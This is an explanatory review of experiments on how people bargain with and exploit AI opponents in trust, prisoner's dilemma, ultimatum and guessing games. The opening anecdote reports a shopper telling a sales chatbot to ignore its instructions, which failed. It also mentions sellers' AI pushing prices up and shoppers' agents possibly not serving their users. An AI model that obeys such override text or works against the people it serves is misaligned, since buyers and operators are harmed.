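# Whether People's Trust in AI Opponents in Bargaining and Games Is Warranted, and How Exploitable It Is

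## The games, and when trust in a machine is warranted

Economists and psychologists study how people deal with machines by having them bargain, or play simple games for money, against a computer opponent. The opponent may be a fixed rule a few lines long or a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can be told to play a game or negotiate. Many people start with a presumption of cooperation, meaning that they expect the machine to cooperate before they have any evidence of how it plays. Whether that expectation is correct is a separate question from how much they could lose to a machine built to exploit it.

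In July 2024 George McGowan, a software engineer in London, haggled over a mattress with Nibble, a chatbot that shops add to their product pages. He began by telling it to ignore its instructions and sell at £500, which didn't work. *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that the price came down from £940 to £870 and that another user got it to £862. A more trusting buyer, who assumed the chatbot was fair and so took £870 to be about the lowest price the shop could manage, would stop haggling there. That assumption would cost the buyer money if the shop would have allowed a larger discount, but the buyer can't see the shop's limit.

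The shop picks that number, according to RetailWire's *Do Online Shoppers Want To Haggle?*, and Nibble, on its page for shop owners, invites them to "stop leaving money on the table". One co-founder, Jamie Ettedgui, denied in 404 Media's *AI Hell Is Begging a Chatbot for a $5 Discount* that the aim is to cheat people, and another, Rosie Bailey, spoke to MediaCat of a "win-win deal". The sales pitch and the denial can be consistent. Suppose the mattress is worth £900 to the buyer and the shop would have accepted £800. At £870, the buyer gains £30 and the shop gains £70.

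Shoppers who know more about prices bargain better with a chatbot. TechRadar's *I tried to bully an AI chatbot* describes staff at a technology site trying the chatbot on another brand's mattress, where at one point it lowered its price from £525 to £524.50. The two mattress specialists, who had records of past prices, ended at £490 and £487.99, and colleagues from other desks did much worse. This is an anecdote from one office, but most shoppers, like those colleagues, lack the specialists' knowledge. Schrager (2026), in *AI is bringing haggling back to holiday shopping*, expects that sellers are using AI to set prices as high as possible, and warns that a shopper's own AI agent may not serve the shopper either.

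### Three games

Bargaining over a mattress is hard to analyse because the buyer doesn't know the seller's lowest price and the seller doesn't know how much the buyer values the mattress. In experimental games, researchers remove this uncertainty by announcing every payoff in advance.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With a common set of payoffs (the person's first, the machine's second) it looks like this:

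| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Person defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the machine cooperates, the person gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the machine defects, the person gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns the person more either way. The machine faces the same payoffs, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that each player needs to know only their own payoffs to reason this way.

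The trust game lets one player move first. In the classic form, which Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, set out, a truster holds $10 and may send any part of it to a recipient. The money triples on the way, and the recipient decides how much to send back. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, cut this down to one choice for each player:

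| | Truster gets | Recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| Truster does not trust | 10 | 10 |
| Truster trusts, recipient honours it | 15 | 15 |
| Truster trusts, recipient betrays it | 8 | 22 |

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) describe a simple game in which a truster can hand over $10. The recipient then has $30 and can either split it evenly or keep $22. A buyer who has paid for a car and is waiting for the seller to hand over the title is in a similar position. A recipient who cares only about money will keep $22 rather than $15. A truster who foresees this will keep the $10, and neither player will get the extra money. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, present this reasoning as the standard prediction for players who want only money.

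The ultimatum game is the closest of the three to haggling. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum, say 10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything.

| Proposer offers | Responder accepts | Responder rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 10 | 5 each | 0 each |
| 1 out of 10 | Proposer 9, responder 1 | 0 each |

A responder who wants only money accepts even 1, because 1 is more than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers no more. If the responder would rather give up 1 than accept a bad deal, the proposer must guess how low an offer the responder will accept. A buyer faces roughly the same choice as the responder when a chatbot presents a price as final, although in a shop the "final" price may be a bluff.

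Experimenters pay real money because people can easily claim that they would be generous or would never be taken in. When points are worth cash, both generosity and excessive suspicion can cost participants money. Bohnet and Zeckhauser converted each point into one US dollar, so payoffs of 10, 15 and 8 points were worth $10, $15 and $8. But a program has no use for its winnings, so cheating it may feel like cheating nobody. Some experimenters therefore designate a real person to receive what the machine earns.

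### One round or many

In a one-shot game, the players meet only once, so the person has no later round in which to punish the machine for how it played. The person can use the machine's past conduct to judge it only if they have heard about it elsewhere. In a repeated game, the same partners play multiple rounds, and each can reward or punish what the other did before.

Tit-for-tat, the best-known rule for doing so, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament, and tit-for-tat won. It won again in a second tournament with 63 entrants, all of whom had seen the first results.

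Suppose each round has a fixed chance of being followed by another. Against tit-for-tat, a partner who always cooperates earns 3 a round. A partner who always defects earns 5 once and then 1 a round, which is less in total if the chance of another round is above one half. A partner who alternately defects and cooperates earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is less than steady cooperation earns if that chance is above two thirds. Above that threshold, no strategy earns more against tit-for-tat than always cooperating, which is why tit-for-tat works.

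If both players know which round is the last, they have no future cooperation to protect in that round, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the final one, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. When two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by mistake, they go on punishing each other in turn. Tit-for-tat's success also depends on the strategies it plays against. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it came fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament that closely copied Axelrod's.

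For people facing machines, the most important difference is between tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, which means cooperating in every round whatever the partner did before. The two look identical as long as the partner cooperates. A partner can tell them apart by defecting once, and can then collect 5 a round from an unconditional cooperator by defecting for the rest of the game. Retaliation prevents this kind of abuse but not every kind, since a player using an extortionate strategy can make cooperation the partner's best reply while keeping most of the gain.

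### Belief, action and outcome

Xie and colleagues define trust as the intention to put one's own interest at risk because of positive expectations about somebody else. This definition combines a belief about what the machine will do with an action based on that belief. It helps to distinguish the belief, the action, and the outcome, which is what the machine then does.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a person can expect the machine to cooperate and still defect. A person who is 90% sure that the machine will cooperate earns 2.7 on average by cooperating and 4.6 by defecting. A person who is only 10% sure earns 0.3 by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting. Both do better by defecting, but the confident person gains 1.9 from it and the sceptic only 1.1, so expecting cooperation strengthens the incentive to defect. A researcher who sees only the defection can't tell whether the person feared that the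 machine would defect or wanted to exploit its cooperation.

In the trust game, a better opinion of the recipient makes handing over money more attractive. But in the ultimatum game, a proposer who thinks the machine will accept anything has a reason to offer it very little. People can also cooperate without trusting the other player, since some do so because they think it is right, whatever they expect in return.

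A player's belief about a machine and the choice they make do not determine the payoff. Two people may hold the same belief and make the same choice, yet one receives 15 and the other 8.

### When trust pays

Take the truster's side in the game with 10, 15, 8 and 22, and write q for the chance that the machine honours trust. Trusting earns 15 with probability q and 8 otherwise. Not trusting earns 10 for certain. Trust therefore pays on average if

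15q + 8(1 − q) > 10.

The left side simplifies to 8 + 7q, so the condition is 7q > 2, or q > 2/7, which is a little under 29%. From here on, trust is "warranted" when it meets this condition, meaning that the machine honours trust often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses from betrayal. Trust can therefore be warranted even in a machine that usually betrays it, such as one that honours trust only one time in three.

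The required chance of two sevenths depends on these payoffs, and it is low because a betrayed truster still has 8 of the original 10. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's general rule is that the required chance equals the loss from betrayal (10 − 8) divided by the gap between the good and bad results (15 − 8). In the classic game, the truster chooses how much to send. For a recipient who returns either a fixed share or nothing, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023) show in *Towards Machines that Trust* that sending money pays if the share returned, times the chance of a return, times the multiplier, exceeds 1. If the money triples and the recipient gives back either half or nothing, the chance of a return must be above two thirds.

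The test also counts only money. Bohnet and Zeckhauser suspected that betrayal hurts beyond the lost cash, and their formula can include that harm. If being cheated feels as bad as losing another 4 points, the payoff of 8 counts as 4, and the required chance of honesty rises to 6/11, about 55%. A person who refuses to trust a machine that is honest 40% of the time may therefore be giving up money without making a mistake. Bohnet and colleagues separate this personal cut-off, which reflects what the person wants, from the person's estimate of how trustworthy the other side is, and only the estimate can be wrong about the machine.

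### Warranted and still exploited

If the machine honours trust 30% of the time, just above the threshold, the truster earns 15 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.7 = 10.1 points on average. Trust is warranted because this is more than the 10 points from not trusting. The machine earns 15 × 0.3 + 22 × 0.7 = 19.9 points on average. Trusting raises the combined total from 20 points to 30, and the machine gets 9.9 of the 10 extra points.

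| Machine honours trust | Truster's average | Machine's average | Is trust warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| 60% of the time | 12.2 | 17.8 | Yes |
| 30% of the time | 10.1 | 19.9 | Yes |
| Never | 8 | 22 | No |

A person's exploitability is how much more an opponent can earn by taking advantage of how they play than by cooperating. A machine that cooperates with a truster earns 15. The most it can earn against somebody who always trusts is 22, so that person's exploitability is 7 points a game. If somebody knows the machine's record and trusts it only if it honours trust at least 30% of the time, the most it can earn is 19.9, so their exploitability is 4.9. If they require at least 90%, their exploitability falls to 0.7. A person who never trusts has an exploitability of zero, but gets only 10 with an honest machine that would have given them 15.

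A person's exploitability depends on how they play, and it exists even if no machine takes advantage of it. Whether their trust is warranted also depends on the machine. The 30% machine leaves its partner slightly better off than if they hadn't trusted it, but 4.9 points worse off than an honest machine would. A rational person may still trust it if no other machine is available, because 10.1 points is better than 10. The buyer who gained £30 on the mattress while the shop gained £70 is in the same position.

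In practice, the truster has to know q. In a single game with an unfamiliar machine, the person can only guess q. In a repeated game, the person can estimate it from experience, but whoever runs the machine can change q afterwards.

Researchers measure people's beliefs about a machine by asking them to predict its move, preferably with a reward for accuracy, and measure their actions by observing what they choose when their own money is at stake. Whether people's trust is warranted depends on how real machines treat those who trust them. For LLMs, researchers can test this by putting the models in the recipient's role and recording how often they honour trust. Measuring exploitability requires designing or training an opponent to earn as much as it can from people, then comparing its earnings with those of a machine that cooperates.

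## What people expect of language models in a guessing game

In April 2024, economists at the University of Edinburgh had 72 students play a guessing game for money, first against one another and then against two language models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports that the students played differently against the models. The models reasoned badly, but there is evidence that the students expected them to reason well, and weaker evidence that they expected them to cooperate.

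### Why reasoning leads to zero

Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Economists call this a p-beauty contest, where p is the fraction. The name goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers find prettiest.

Even if everybody picks 100, the target is only 67, so picking a number above 67 makes little sense. If all the players see this and stay at or below 67, the target can't be above 45. If they see that too, it can't be above 30. Barak and Costa-Gomes count eleven such steps before only zero is left.

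Most people stop reasoning well before they reach zero. Level-k reasoning, a common model of this, starts with a level-0 player who picks at random and so averages 50. A level-1 player assumes that everybody else is at level 0 and picks two thirds of 50, or about 33. Level 2 picks 22, level 3 picks 15, and only a player who continues without limit reaches zero. In the first well-known experiment, by Rosemarie Nagel in 1995, the average choice was about 37 and nobody chose zero (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, *Strategizing with AI*, 2025). A player who chose zero in that group would have done badly, because the way to win is to think only slightly further ahead than the others.

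With only two players, zero can't lose. If they pick a and b, the average is (a + b)/2 and the target is (a + b)/3. The target is below the average, so the lower number is always closer. Zero therefore beats any other number and ties with another zero. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant, meaning that no other choice ever does better. It is hard to spot. In an earlier study that Alekseenko and colleagues cite, only 10% of students and 37% of the audience at academic conferences on decision-making chose zero in the two-player game.

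Adding a third player makes the best choice depend on what you expect the others to do, which is why the Edinburgh experiment used three. Suppose the other two pick 30 and 60. If you pick 0, the average is 30 and the target is 20, so the player at 30 wins. If you pick 25, the average is 38.3 and the target is 25.6, so you win.

### What the students did

Few of the students had any training in game theory. They first played six versions of the contest against other students in the room, including the three-player version with a £3 prize. Next they predicted how the 17 others in their session had chosen. Then they played the three-player version again, this time against ChatGPT and Claude. Players who tied split the prize, and nobody saw any results until the end.

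The average choice was 29 against other students and 23 against the models. Half of the students chose a lower number against the models, by an average of 18.2 points, and just over a third chose a higher one, by an average of 7.3. Three students (4.2%) chose zero against other students, and 11 (15.3%) chose it against the models.

Much of the fall in the average comes from those zeros. Without them, the averages are 30.5 and 27.2. Students who could solve the two-player game also seemed more likely to choose zero against the models, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of this group, giving 12 members in the definition and 17 in the statistical test.

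### From choices to beliefs

A lower number suggests that a student expected lower numbers from the models. The experimenters didn't check this directly. They paid students for accurate predictions about other students but didn't ask for predictions about the models. Instead, they asked students to explain their choice against the models in an unpaid, open-ended question.

Barak and Costa-Gomes analyse the answers of the 11 students who chose zero. Six wrote that the models could reason their way to zero or would know this kind of puzzle. Four expected the models to cooperate by picking zero so that everybody could share the prize. The remaining student expected the models to cooperate at least with each other.

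The finding about cooperation therefore rests on four or five people out of 72. It is also odd, because players in this game gain nothing by cooperating. The prize is £3 whatever they choose. Three players who all pick zero get £1 each. They would also get £1 each by all picking 25, but then any of them could drop to 24 and take the whole £3. Sharing is stable only at zero. Students who expect a rational model and students who expect a cooperative one will therefore both expect it to pick zero, so researchers can't tell from the students' choices which belief they hold. The prisoner's dilemma is a better test of whether people expect cooperation, because two players who cooperate in it earn more than two who don't.

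The order of the games is a more serious problem. Every student played all the human rounds first, so some may have chosen lower numbers against the models simply because they had thought about the game for longer. The prediction task, which made them think hard about other players' choices, came in between. In three of the four sessions, the matching human game came fourth or fifth, after some practice. In the other session it came first, which left the most room for learning. Barak and Costa-Gomes reran the comparison without that session:

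| | All 72 students | 54 students, without that session |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the average choice | 6 points (p = 0.004) | 4.1 points (p = 0.153) |
| Students choosing zero against humans | 3 | 3 |
| Students choosing zero against the models | 11 (p = 0.024) | 9 (p = 0.066) |

The p-values give the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the type of opponent had no effect. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, neither result is significant without the fourth session. Excluding that session makes the sample smaller, so significance is harder to reach, but the gap also shrank. For the overall gap to be 6 points, the gap in the excluded session must have been about 12, which is what learning would produce. The rise in zeros holds up better without that session than the fall in the average does. Having half of the students face the models first would have separated the effect of learning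 from the effect of the opponent.

The two games differed in other ways too. The experimenters always paid students for the game against the models, but for only two randomly drawn decisions from the human rounds, so students had more reason to concentrate when playing the models. The experimenters also described the opponents as "advanced" language models, and that word alone may have led students to choose lower numbers.

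In a later experiment, *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had 1,395 people bid in an auction where both bidders pay but only the higher one wins the prize. The researchers varied what people were told about their opponent separately from whom they actually faced. Telling people that their opponent was, or might be, an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered the typical price by 8.8% of the prize's value. Calling the opponent simply "an AI" had no detectable effect. An auction differs from a guessing game, but the result suggests that people respond more to a claim about a machine's skill than to its being a machine.

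Barak and Costa-Gomes posted their paper in May 2025 and haven't revised it since. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

### A false belief that cost nothing

The experimenters had given the same game to ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Claude (version 2) two months earlier. Both chose 50, so the students who expected these two models to reason their way to zero were wrong. Claude calculated that the target could be at most about 67, then chose 50 as a compromise. ChatGPT attributed its choice of a middling number to the "centipede game", which is a different game. Level-0 players, who do no strategic reasoning, also choose 50 on average.

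Their mistake didn't cost them anything. With both models at 50, the results for a student would have been:

| Student picks | Average | Target | Student's distance | Models' distance | Student gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 27.8 | £3 |
| 23 | 41.0 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 22.7 | £3 |
| 29 | 43.0 | 28.7 | 0.3 | 21.3 | £3 |
| 49 | 49.7 | 33.1 | 15.9 | 16.9 | £3 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | £1 |
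| 51 | 50.3 | 33.6 | 17.4 | 16.4 | £0 |

Every whole number from 0 to 49 wins the full prize. The students' average choice against humans, 29, would have been almost exactly on target, but the closest guess wins the same prize however far it is from the target.

Students who chose zero because they expected the models to be perfectly rational earned more than they would have if they had been right. Two perfectly rational models would also have picked zero, and the student would have received £1 from a three-way tie. Because the models played naively, the student got £3.

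Other opponents would have made zero a costly choice. Call the models' numbers a and b, with a the lower and above zero. If the student picks 0, the target is 2(a + b)/9. The model at a beats the student if a is less than twice the target:

a < 4(a + b)/9, which simplifies to a < 0.8b.

Picking zero therefore loses whenever the lower of the two models' guesses is less than four fifths of the higher one. This can happen when one model reasons further than the other, but not when they reason equally well or equally badly. If ChatGPT had stayed at 50 and Claude had picked anything from 1 to 39, Claude would have won.

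Two machines working together could do this on purpose, with one picking 100 to raise the average and the other picking 29. If the student picks zero, the average is 43 and the target is 28.7, so the machines take the whole £3. If all three players had picked zero, the machines would have had only £2 between them. On this reasoning, the student who expected the models to cooperate had a good argument against choosing zero.

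### How newer models play

More recent models no longer pick 50. Alekseenko and colleagues had five models from 2024 and 2025 play classic versions of the game, asking each model 50 times. In Nagel's version, where people averaged about 37, the models averaged between 3 and 22. Model size also affects the choice, with averages among older Llama models falling from 53 for the smallest to 18 for the largest. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) proposes that a model's size determines how many steps of reasoning its choices reflect.

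Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same model can play differently against different opponents. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, told 28 models either that they were playing humans or that they were playing other AI models. GPT-3.5 typically picked 50 in both cases. Twelve newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically picked 0 against AIs but mostly about 20 against humans. It is enough here to read these choices as reflecting an expectation that people reason less far than machines do, though Kim goes further and takes them as a sign of self-awareness.

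Lower guesses don't always mean better play. In the two-player game against students, where a guess of zero can't lose, all five of Alekseenko and colleagues' models averaged between 19 and 26. Their prompt told each model that it had the same skills as its opponents, which may have led it to imitate a student. Another explanation, which Teo (2026) argues for in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, is that models recall the solutions of famous games from their training text and don't work them out from the payoffs. If so, a model may do well at the standard game and still miss the easier logic of the two-player one.

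A student who chose zero against newer models could lose. The table below applies the Edinburgh rules to several pairs of opponents. The Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 numbers are Kim's medians for play against humans. The Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o numbers are Alekseenko and colleagues' averages for a three-player game where the target was 0.7 times the average, which is close to two thirds.

| Opponents | Student picks 0 | Student picks 23 |
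|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 at 50, Claude 2 at 50 | £3 | £3 |
| Two models at 0 | £1 | £0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 at 16, GPT-5 at 22 | £0 | £0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 at 10, GPT-4o at 23 | £0 | £0 |

These pairings are only illustrations, since a model's answers vary and nobody ran these exact games. Still, a student who picks 23 wins only in the first row, which shows that the students' success depended on facing two weak players.

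The newest models still have trouble predicting people. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 20 models play the guessing game against recorded human choices, given the averages from earlier rounds. The best models, including the older GPT-4.1, won 17% of their sessions, while Claude Opus 5 won 16% and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%. Those rates are hard to judge without knowing the group size, because an average player in a group of ten wins about 10% of the time. But there is no sign in the ranking that more capable models are better at this game. Winning depends on knowing how far real people will reason, and a model that overestimates this picks too low.

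## One-shot games: people expect machines to cooperate but often do not cooperate back

Players in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma can gain by cooperating, unlike the Edinburgh students in the guessing game. Studies of these games usually find that people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine than with a human. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) call this gap the machine penalty in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*.

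People might not cooperate with machines because they distrust them, or because they trust them and see no harm in taking advantage of them. People who distrust machines will be hard to cheat, but those who trust them may hand over their money whenever they have to move first.

### Distrust or exploitation

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) describes nine online experiments that tested which explanation is right. The 1,975 participants, all in the United States, each played one game once in 2019 or 2020, either with another person or with "artificial intelligence software that makes its own choices". They earned two cents per point. In eight of the experiments, they also predicted their partner's move.

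The researchers recorded how often people cooperated with each other in each game, then had a simple program cooperate at random at the same rate. Because the program cooperated as often as human partners did on average, any difference in how people treated it came from knowing it was a machine.

In this version of the trust game, the truster can end the game with 30 points for each player or let the recipient decide. The recipient then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100, which leaves the truster with nothing. By then the recipient knows that the truster has cooperated and can no longer betray them, so distrust can't explain why a recipient betrays a machine, although it could explain why a truster won't let a machine decide.

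In the other three games of the first set, both players choose at the same time (the person's points come first):

| | Both cooperate | Only the machine defects | Only the person defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 70, 70 | 0, 100 | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |
| Chicken | 70, 70 | 20, 100 | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |
| Stag hunt | 100, 100 | 0, 50 | 50, 0 | 50, 50 |

Chicken is like two cars meeting on a narrow road, where each driver wants the other to give way but the worst result comes if neither does. In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner loses 50 points by doing so, which only makes sense for someone who wants to finish ahead. Karpus and colleagues included the stag hunt to check whether people simply like beating machines.

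| | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the machine | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the machine to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, truster | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, recipient | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

In every game, people expected about as much cooperation from the machine as from a human. But recipients honoured a machine's trust less than half as often as a human's. If the type of partner made no difference, a gap that large would occur less than once in a million experiments. Karpus and colleagues use the term "algorithm exploitation" for people's greater willingness to take advantage of a cooperative machine than of a cooperative human.

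The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken is weaker. Cooperation was 13 points lower with the machine in both games, with p-values of 0.028 and 0.025, but these come from one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would put both just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Distrust may also explain part of the drop in the prisoner's dilemma, since the share of people who expected cooperation was 7 points lower with the machine, and a sample of 201 is too small to rule out a real difference. Still, among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the machine, as the exploitation account predicts.

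The stag hunt gave little evidence that people want to beat machines, because the 6-point drop in cooperation could easily be chance. People cooperated with the machine when doing so was in their own interest. This fits their written reasons, in which those who cooperated with a machine more often mentioned their own interests and those who cooperated with a human more often mentioned the benefit to both.

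Of the 46 trusters who predicted that the machine would betray them, 31 trusted it anyway. That can be sensible, because a truster gives up a certain 30 points for a chance q of getting 70. Trusting earns more on average if 70q > 30, or q > 3/7 (about 43%), so even someone who thinks betrayal slightly more likely than not can expect to gain by trusting.

People's trust in the machine was warranted. It honoured their trust 75% of the time, as often as human recipients had, so people who trusted it earned 52.5 points on average. When the machine was the truster, people honoured its trust only 34% of the time. Trusting therefore earned it about 24 points on average, less than the 30 it would have had by ending the game.

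### Kindness and guilt

The original instructions compared the AI's development to human decision-making, which may have encouraged people to expect human-like cooperation. Karpus and colleagues therefore ran four more experiments, with 422 people in the trust game and 214 in Chicken. They told half the participants nothing about how the AI reasoned and the other half that its winnings would go to the institution it represented. Neither group expected less cooperation from the AI than from a human, and recipients in the trust game still exploited the AI. In Chicken, people cooperated more than before. The researchers suspect this was partly because the pandemic had made people more cautious and cooperative, so the trust-game result is more reliable.

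A recipient might excuse betrayal by reasoning that the truster only wanted the 70 points. The ninth experiment removed this excuse with a new game called Reciprocity. The person moves first and can end the game or pass the turn to the partner. The partner can then end the game or pass the turn back, which is risky and can't earn the partner anything extra. If the partner passes it back, the person chooses between $1 each and $2 for themselves with nothing for the partner.

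Most people began by trusting their partner, whether it was a machine (91%) or a human (86%). Once the partner had been kind to them, 43% shared the money with a human but only 22% with a machine. Each group had about 50 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Those who took everything from a machine reported significantly less guilt than those who took everything from a human.

American players who exploited a cooperative partner in the trust game or prisoner's dilemma rated their guilt on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 1.5 with a human partner and 0.7 with a machine. People who would feel very guilty about exploiting a human mostly don't do it, so they are missing from the first average. The difference in how guilty people would feel is probably larger than these ratings suggest.

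People may exploit machines because they don't feel guilty about it, but the experiments can't establish this, because people rated their feelings only after choosing and seeing the result. Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people cooperate with each other partly to reciprocate the other person's sacrifice. A program that does what its makers built it to do doesn't seem to give anything up, so people may feel they owe it nothing.

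### A smaller gap in Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues gave the same trust game and prisoner's dilemma to 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played these games in 2019. The Japanese instructions were translated from the originals, and the machine again cooperated as often as local people did with each other.

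| | US, with a human | US, with the machine | Japan, with a human | Japan, with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, truster | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, recipient | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The evidence is too weak to support Karpus and colleagues' conclusion that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan. Japanese recipients honoured a machine's trust 10 percentage points less often than a human's. The difference isn't statistically significant, but by the researchers' own calculation, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

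There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. The difference between the countries is significant in the trust game (p = 0.006), but in the prisoner's dilemma it isn't, at least among people who expected their partner to cooperate. The Japanese players took part two years later and came from a different recruitment website, so country wasn't the only difference. But the American trust-game experiments of 2020 found the same exploitation as those of 2019, so the later date probably doesn't explain much.

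A machine in the truster's role would earn 39 points on average by trusting Japanese recipients, more than the 30 it could keep by not trusting. It would be better off not trusting American recipients.

Japanese players who exploited a machine reported much more guilt than Americans did (2.5 versus 0.7), and felt about as bad as they did about exploiting a human. An earlier study found that people in Japan are more likely than Americans to believe that robots can have emotions, which might explain this. Japanese players may also have been more likely to imagine that a person would benefit from the machine's winnings, although nobody actually benefited.

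### Equal cooperation for different reasons

Unlike some other experiments, *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found that people in one-shot games were as likely to cooperate with an artificial agent as with a human. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory, and the agent played on behalf of a real person. A gap in cooperation appeared only when the same partners played repeatedly. However, people who expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to exploit the agent than a human.

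Exploitation can rise while cooperation stays about the same if people defect against a machine less often out of fear and more often for profit.

This is roughly what Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, found with 402 people in the United Kingdom. Each person played ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, with partners labelled as humans or AI bots and, in eight of the games, with a gender. They cooperated with humans 50.7% of the time and with bots 47.8%, a difference that could be chance. But when they defected, they had predicted that the partner would cooperate in 29.9% of cases with humans and 41.1% with bots. As shares of all choices, this gives:

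| | With a human | With a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 51% | 48% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to defect | 35% | 31% |
| Defected, expecting the partner to cooperate | 15% | 21% |

The partners were all simulated, and a random draw decided each move whether the partner was labelled human or bot. Players met ten partners in quick succession, which may have made some suspect that the "humans" were programs too and would have narrowed the gap in cooperation. Bazazi and colleagues instead suggest that giving a bot a gender makes it seem more human, but they didn't test this by comparing the others with a bot that had no gender information.

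The gender label had a much larger effect than the AI label. People cooperated with "female" bots 55% of the time and with "male" bots 40% of the time. The gap was wider for supposed humans, at 62% for those labelled female and 39% for those labelled male. When people defected against a partner labelled male, whether human or bot, it was mostly because they expected that partner to defect. Nearly half of the defections against partners labelled female were attempts to profit from expected cooperation. Most of the extra exploitation of bots came from male participants, who cooperated with bots 43% of the time and with humans 48%, while female participants treated the two almost identically.

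### When ChatGPT decides for somebody else

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, did find distrust. It recruited 3,552 people, of whom 2,905 played five games and the rest tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. In the games, ChatGPT made decisions for another participant, who received whatever it earned. In some versions, chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, and in others the participant could delegate to it. The researchers had collected the answers beforehand from an early version of ChatGPT.

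When the use of AI was disclosed, each player made one choice that would apply if the other person decided and another that would apply if ChatGPT did. All the differences below are statistically significant.

| | Other person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Money returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
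| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most common answer in the coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Comparing the games helps separate the two explanations. In the stag hunt, a player who expects cooperation loses money by defecting, so the drop there suggests doubt about what ChatGPT would do. The same goes for the coordination game, in which two players choose from a list of five planets and earn more if they match, because nobody can exploit a partner by failing to match. But doubt can't explain why recipients in the trust game sent back less, since they decided how much to return assuming ChatGPT had already trusted them.

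Questionnaire answers also support both explanations. On a scale from 0 to 4, people rated the AI's trustworthiness and cooperativeness at 2.08 and humans' at 2.25. Their concern for equality was 2.99 when AI decided and 3.26 when a human did. The differences are small, and because people rated AI in general after the games, the ratings measure belief less directly than a prediction of one partner's move would.

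The doubts were wrong for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where ChatGPT always cooperated. They were right for the trust game, where it often handed over money as the truster but returned little as the recipient. A truster in that game gives up 2 units. Human recipients returned 2.55 on average to human trusters, so trusting them was slightly profitable. When ChatGPT took over decisions at random, trusters earned less than they did in games without AI.

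People who knew only that the other player might have delegated to ChatGPT behaved much as they did towards a human, even though they thought delegation was common. Players delegated about 40% of their decisions. Cooperation fell only when people knew for certain that AI was deciding.

### Do the studies conflict?

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is the easiest game to compare across the studies:

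| | Country | What made the machine's choices | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues | United States | Program copying human frequencies | 49% | 36% |
| Karpus and colleagues | Japan | Program copying human frequencies | 41% | 42% |
| Bazazi and colleagues | United Kingdom | Random draw | 51% | 48% |
| Dvorak and colleagues | United Kingdom | ChatGPT, for a person | 56% | 49% |

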